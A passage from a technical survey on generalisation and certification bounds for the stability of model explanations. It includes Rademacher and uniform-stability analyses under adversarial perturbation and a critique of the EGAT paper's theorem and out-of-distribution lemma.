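Researchers have applied similar ideas to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset used to find a circuit and keeps the components that appear consistently. If the method deletes each example with probability 0.9 and requires 95 per cent agreement, its certificate covers any five insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, but not perturbations of an input. For those, *Formal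 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a formal verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's throughout a neighbourhood of an input. All the circuits found this way passed the robustness test, while many of those found by sampling inputs did not, but verification took longer.

### Certificates for predictions and for explanations

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that tests of a model's predictions on ordinary data can miss a serious fault in its explanations. Their proof uses a feature that is always zero in the test data. For instance, the models $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ give identical predictions when $x_2=0$, so they have the same accuracy and calibration on these data. But their saliency maps are $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$, and their predictions differ when $x_2$ is nonzero.

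The theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues covers only predictions on the test data, so it does not establish their claim that certified adversarial robustness also fails to distinguish such models. A robustness certificate also covers perturbed inputs, including those where $x_2$ is not zero, and the second model's output changes much faster there.

A stability certificate would not detect the fault either. Both models are linear, so their saliency maps do not change with the input and their certified radii are infinite. Shakhovska and colleagues detect the difference by comparing the model's sensitivity to each feature with a trusted reference, which a stability certificate does not require.

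## Generalisation bounds for inputs the model has not seen

A certificate applies to one input at a time, but developers also need to know whether attributions that are stable on the training data will be stable on new inputs. Researchers have proved useful bounds for predictions under attack, and these extend to attribution penalties in one-layer models. For deep networks, the March 2026 paper on explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT) states a bound that includes changes in the attribution, but the proof has serious gaps.

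### Linear classifiers under attack

An attacker who can move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower a linear classifier's margin, $y\langle w,x\rangle$, by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Yin and colleagues used this to calculate how much an attack adds to the Rademacher complexity. They assume that $\|w\|_p\le W$ and that the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and non-increasing in the margin.

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of scores without an attack and $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ the class of lowest margins that the attacker can produce. If $1/p+1/q=1$, then

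$$\max\left\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\ c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\right\}\ \le\ \mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples, and $c$ a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for every problem. The factor $d^{1/q}$ is the largest possible ratio of $\|w\|_1$ to $\|w\|_p$.

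With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $W=1$ and 50,000 examples, the attack adds at most the following amounts to the complexity:

| Limit on the weights | Attack term | 784 features | 150,528 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | $\varepsilon W/\sqrt n$ | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Euclidean length | $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| Largest absolute weight | $\varepsilon W d/\sqrt n$ | 0.35 | 67 |

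The first row has the best bound partly because it allows the fewest classifiers. The lower bound in the theorem shows that a better proof could not remove the dependence on dimension from the other two rows. A particular trained classifier can still have a small generalisation gap, because the complexity depends on the whole class.

Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for ReLU networks. It contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the known upper bounds without an attack depend only logarithmically on the dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they avoided the explicit $\sqrt d$ by limiting the 1-norm of the first layer's weights, but that result uses a surrogate that can overestimate the adversarial loss. In tests with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, a 1-norm penalty on the weights reduced the gap under attack.

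### Uniform stability and robust overfitting

Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) explains this through uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced and the model is retrained. Explanation stability instead measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes and the model stays the same.

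Suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters and changes with them at a rate of at most $L$, and that its gradient with respect to the parameters changes with the input at a rate of at most $L_z$. After $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with small enough step sizes $\alpha_t$, the expected gap under attack is at most

$$L\left(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

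The term with $n$ shrinks as the sample grows, but the attack term does not. The attack term arises because a tiny change in the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, which makes the gradient of the adversarial loss jump by up to $2L_z\varepsilon$.

To explain why early stopping helps, Xiao and colleagues add the optimisation error, which falls as training continues. With a fixed step size $\alpha$ and a starting distance $D$ from the best parameters, the excess over the lowest possible risk is at most

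$$\left(2LL_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\right)T\alpha+\frac{D^2}{T\alpha}+L^2\alpha .$$

With $L=L_z=D=1$, 50,000 examples and an attack budget of $8/255$, the attack contributes 0.063 to the bracket and the sample size only 0.00004. The bound is lowest when $T\alpha$ is about 4, compared with 158 without an attack, so minimising it means stopping about 40 times earlier. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate, test accuracy under attack fell faster for larger budgets, which is consistent with the formula.

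Still, a rising upper bound allows for overfitting but does not show that it must happen. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but it applies to the distance between two sets of trained parameters, which can differ even when their losses are the same. For linear classifiers, the attack term makes the upper bound too loose when the sample is large. The weights can move only a limited distance in a fixed number of steps, so the theorem of Yin and colleagues applies and the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows.

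*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) warns that limited sensitivity does not by itself imply a generalisation bound, and says the same warning applies to explanations. For example, a linear model's saliency map is perfectly stable, but with 784 features the model can fit any labels on ten linearly independent images, so its predictions on new images can be no better than guesses.

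### One-layer models with an attribution penalty

For one-layer models, the loss with the 1-norm attribution penalty equals the adversarial loss when $\lambda=1$ and the budget is $\ell_\infty$. Both kinds of bound for the adversarial loss therefore apply to the penalised loss without a new proof.

The equivalence requires a convex loss and the Rademacher bound requires a bounded one, but a non-constant convex loss is unbounded over all possible scores. Limiting the inputs and weights solves this problem. For example, if every feature lies between −1 and 1, the absolute weights sum to at most 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then the logistic loss under attack never exceeds $\ln(1+e^{1.1})\approx 1.39$.

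With 784 features and 50,000 examples, the complexity without an attack is at most 0.017 by a standard estimate, and the attack adds 0.0004. With 95 per cent probability, the true average of the penalised loss is at most about 0.06 above its average on the sample. The bound is informative because 0.06 is small compared with 0.69, the clean loss of a model whose weights are all zero.

The bound is much less informative about the attributions. In this example the penalty can never exceed 0.1, because the logistic loss rises no faster than the margin falls. If we bound the penalty as the difference between the adversarial and clean losses, their generalisation gaps add up to about 0.12, which is more than the penalty's whole range. A direct bound on the penalty could be tighter, but it would still apply to attributions of the loss between two neighbouring inputs, not to the change in the attribution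 map that a user sees.

### Why bounds on outputs are not enough

For a deep network, a developer could in principle apply the Rademacher inequality to any bounded measure of instability, such as the largest change in the saliency map within the budget. The complexity of that measure is hard to estimate, because a saliency map is a derivative, and complexity estimates for a network's outputs do not bound the complexity of its derivatives.

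The functions $1+0.01\sin(x/0.001+\theta)$ are shifted copies of the earlier ripple. A single ball of radius 0.01 around the constant function 1 covers all their outputs. But the slopes of two copies can differ by 20, so a single ball covering all the slopes needs a radius of at least 10. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the covering number for the explanations from a covering number for the outputs.

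For two-layer ReLU networks with a Barron semi-norm of at most $Q$, which limits the weight-decay penalty, Lunk and colleagues bound the complexity by a multiple of $Q/\sqrt n$ plus a term for the output at zero. They also use covering numbers to study the largest rise in the output within the budget. This controls how far an attacker can move the output, but not how far the saliency map can turn. The map of a two-layer ReLU network can still jump when the weights are small. Lunk and colleagues note that no comparable framework exists for deeper feedforward networks, apart from residual networks.

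### EGAT's generalisation bound

Chen and colleagues define the loss for their bound as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\mathbf 1\big[\text{wrong class at }x+\delta\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{G}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the attribution, $G$ a limit on its length and $\alpha$ a weight. They assume that the model's output and its attribution are Lipschitz in the input, with constants $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_\Phi$. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-p$, the true average of this loss exceeds the average on the sample by no more than

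$$O\!\left(\frac{(\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi)\sqrt d+\log(1/p)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The proof treats the whole loss as Lipschitz in the input, but the classification part is not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A standard fix is to replace that part with the ramp loss, which Yin and colleagues use for multiclass classifiers. The ramp loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the correct class's lead grows from zero to a margin $\gamma$. The bound would then contain $\kappa_f/\gamma$, so a small margin would make it large.

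The next step is wrong because the Lipschitz condition alone does not imply a complexity of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the Lipschitz constant. Suppose every two inputs in the sample are at least a distance $s$ apart. A function with Lipschitz constant $1/s$ can then take the values 0 and 1 on the sample in any pattern. The class of all such functions fits random labels perfectly, so its Rademacher complexity is one half, the highest possible for losses between 0 and 1.

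In high dimensions, a very small constant is enough. Among 25,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels with three random colour values each, any two are at least about 157 apart, so the constant can be as low as 0.0064. The true complexity is one half, while the expression in the proof gives about 0.016 before its unstated constant is included. Using four times as many images would halve the expression but not change the true complexity. Photographs are closer together than random images, but the theorem's assumptions don't exclude random images.

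The problem is milder with few features, but the sample still has to grow quickly. With $d$ features, $n$ points in a cube with sides of length 1 can lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so halving the spacing with ten features takes 1,024 times as many points. At a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, four times as many points would halve the bound. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, note a similar difficulty in local regression, where the required sample grows exponentially with the number of features. EGAT's rate might hold for a more restricted class, such as networks with limits on their weights, but the proof uses no such limits.

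Even if the rate were correct, the bound would give no useful number for EGAT's experiments. With the usual $d = 150{,}528$ values per image and $n \approx 25{,}000$ images in the VLCS benchmark, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 2.5, while the classification loss is at most 1. Small Lipschitz constants could lower the bound, but Chen and colleagues do not report theirs, and the $O$ notation omits another constant.

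EGAT also trains with Grad-CAM, while its theorem assumes that $\Phi$ is the gradient of the output. That gradient is discontinuous in a ReLU network, so no finite $\kappa_\Phi$ exists. The proof gives $\kappa_f+\alpha\kappa_\Phi/G$, but the theorem omits the factor $\alpha/G$. Without the division by $G$, scaling down the whole saliency map improves the bound even though the ranking of the features stays the same.

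Chen and colleagues claim that EGAT has provably lower generalisation error than standard adversarial training under unseen perturbations. The theorem would not establish this even if its proof were complete. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary adversarial loss and removes $\kappa_\Phi$ from the bound, so for any given model the explanation term increases both the loss and its bound. EGAT might train models with a smaller $\kappa_f$, but experiments would have to test that. A fall in $\kappa_f$ from 1.0 to 0.7 would not lower the total if the explanation term added 0.5. Even a method with a lower upper bound could have a higher actual error.

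A developer with spare data can avoid the complexity by testing the finished model on inputs not used in training. With 1,000 such inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured share of inputs with unstable explanations within about 4 percentage points of the true share, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate is only as reliable as the attack or certificate used to decide whether each explanation is unstable.

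### The out-of-distribution lemma

EGAT's Lemma 1 compares two images that contain the same object on different backgrounds. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the backgrounds, the lemma states that

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}})-f(x_{\text{train}})\|\ \le\ \|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ contains the slopes along the background features. This is a standard second-order bound, and it is correct if the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\kappa_\Phi$. In the toy model $1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$, let $x_1$ be the object and $x_2$ the background. At $(1,0)$ the background slope is 11, so raising $x_2$ by 0.5 raises the score by 5.5. The lemma allows a change of up to $5.5+1.25=6.75$.

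Real changes of background are too large for the lemma to be much use. Suppose that half of an image's 150,528 values belong to the background and each changes by 0.3. Then $\|\Delta\|$ is about 82, and the second term alone is about $3{,}400\,\kappa_\Phi$. Unless $\kappa_\Phi$ is below 0.0003, the lemma's bound on the change in the output is above 1, and a single class's probability can't change by more than 1 anyway.

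The lemma also requires the object to occupy the same pixels in both images. It therefore doesn't cover two photographs of one dog in different positions, or adversarial examples that alter the dog, although Chen and colleagues also apply the result to adversarial robustness. Covering those cases would require the full gradient.

From this lemma they conclude that EGAT models have "provably smaller output deviation" than adversarially trained ones when the background changes. But the lemma applies to models trained by either method and does not show how training affects the two terms. They argue that penalising changes in the attribution makes the model rely less on the background, but it need not. For example, the score $x_{\text{object}}+5x_{\text{background}}$ has a perfectly stable saliency map, yet moving the background feature by 1 changes the output by 5.

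EGAT's guide map might still reduce reliance on the background in practice. The experiments did not compare EGAT with plain adversarial training, and even the version without the guide map kept the term that penalises changes in the attribution. Penalising the size of the input gradient acts more directly on the first term of the lemma. This gave higher accuracy than EGAT in three of the twelve tests on a new VLCS collection, lower accuracy in eight and the same accuracy in one.

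### Explanations that shrink the class of models

A developer who knows something about what a good explanation should look like can exclude models whose explanations don't fit. The smaller class of models that remains may have lower complexity, and so a tighter bound on prediction error. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses this approach with a penalty $\phi(h,x)$ that is zero when model $h$ has an acceptable explanation at input $x$.

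Their first result concerns the explanations themselves. If a model meets the constraint on $k$ random inputs, then with probability at least $1-p$ its average penalty on new inputs is at most

$$2\,\mathfrak R_k(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/p)}{2k}},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of penalties for all the models that training could choose. We could let $\phi$ be 1 if an attacker can change the top features at $x$ and 0 otherwise, which would give a bound on explanation stability for new inputs. The unsolved part is again the complexity, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that $\mathcal G$ can be extremely large. With 150 inputs and $p=0.05$, the second term alone is 0.12.

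The main theorem bounds the prediction error of a model that fits the labels as well as possible while keeping its average penalty below $\tau$. The bound includes the complexity of the models that approximately meet this constraint, plus the error of the best model that meets a slightly stricter one. Tightening the constraint lowers the complexity but can raise the error of the best model. If the task requires the top feature to change between nearby inputs, as with the product $x_1x_2$, a strict constraint can exclude every accurate model.

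The benefit can be large when the developer knows the right gradient. Consider a linear model whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and whose weights must lie within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a known direction. Under the theorem, this constraint reduces the usual complexity bound to about a tenth of its value with 784 features, but only to 40 per cent with ten. Since the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, the constrained model with 784 features needs about a hundredth as many examples to reach the same bound as the unconstrained one.

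For two-layer ReLU networks, the constraint keeps the gradient within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a hidden unit switches on, so each unit must either switch on in the same place as a unit of the reference network or have a small weight. With $m$ hidden units and absolute output weights that sum to at most $B$, the new bound is tighter than the usual one only when $\tau<2B/(3m)$. For example, with 100 units and $B=10$, $\tau$ must be below about 0.067.

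This constraint also bears on stability, though Pukdee and colleagues did not set out to show this. If the two models' gradients stay within $\tau$ of each other, a perturbation can move the new model's saliency map by at most $2\tau$ more than it moves the reference model's map. A linear reference network has a constant map, so the new map can move by at most $2\tau$. But the guarantee requires a trustworthy reference, and a model that must agree this closely with a linear one has little room to fit a nonlinear task.

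In practice, a model that meets the constraint on a sample may not meet it on new inputs. Pukdee and colleagues compared two training methods in a synthetic test with two-layer networks and 20 inputs with known gradients. One used a simple penalty on the gradient error, and the other alternated between fitting the labels and moving towards models that meet the constraint. On new inputs, the alternating method matched the true gradients more closely than the simple penalty, which resembles most of the stability regularisers in this field.

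### How well local explanations fit new points

Li and colleagues study explanations that approximate the model $f$ near an input with a simpler function, such as a linear one. Let $g_{x'}$ be the explanation made at $x'$. Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, draws an input $x$ from the data and a nearby point $x'$, then records how badly the explanation made at $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$:

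$$\mathrm{MNF}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{x'}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

Lower MNF values mean a better fit. The paper's Theorem 1 uses explanations to bound prediction error. The model's squared error on new data is at most four times its training error, plus multiples of the MNF and a complexity term. Theorem 2 bounds the quality of the explanations, limiting the MNF on new data to its value on the sample plus a similar term.

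The complexity term contains a factor $\rho$ that depends on how much the neighbourhoods of different examples overlap. It equals 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and $\sqrt n$ when none overlap. For linear explanations, the rest of the term typically falls as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 examples, $\rho$ can range from 1 to 100, and at 100 it cancels the benefit of the sample size. Wider neighbourhoods reduce $\rho$ but are harder for a simple function to fit.

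On several regression datasets with few features, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood sizes for which $\rho$ grew only as about $n^{0.2}$ and the MNF did not rise sharply. At that rate, ignoring constants, $\rho$ would be about 6 for 10,000 examples. For images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives an earlier bound for local linear explanations, which assumes that the model's output has limited variance in each neighbourhood.

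A low MNF does not imply stable feature scores. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data. The explanations $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ then make identical predictions, so one input could receive the first and its neighbour the second with no loss of fit, even though the entire score moves from one feature to the other. Similarly, the ripple has an unstable saliency map, but the constant 1 is a linear explanation of it with a squared error of at most 0.0001.

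### What a small gap leaves open

Even with a small generalisation gap, explanations can be unstable if the training loss is still high, as IG-NORM's attribution term was on MNIST. The bounds also use the loss at the worst perturbation of each training example, but developers usually measure the loss with PGD, which can miss that perturbation. If PGD finds an average instability of 0.1 and the true worst-case average is 0.3, adding the gap to 0.1 gives a bound that is too low.

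An average can also hide serious failures. If instability ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.05, up to one input in twenty could have a completely unstable explanation, and the bound does not identify which. Li and colleagues note the same limit for their second theorem, which gives no guarantee for the explanation at any particular point.

Each bound also applies only to a specific type of attack and a maximum perturbation size. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel covers every perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.02, because no single pixel can then change by more. It does not cover a perturbation that changes even one pixel by 0.03. The standard bounds also do not cover new inputs from a different source, such as a wildlife camera at another location, because they require the training examples and the new inputs to come from the same distribution.

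Faithfulness is harder to include in a bound, because a bound needs a loss that can be measured on the training sample. As *Rethinking Robustness* notes, true attributions are often unavailable, so there may be nothing to compare the model's attributions with. Pukdee and colleagues cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that makes this problem more pressing: without further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, common attribution methods do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if its input changed.
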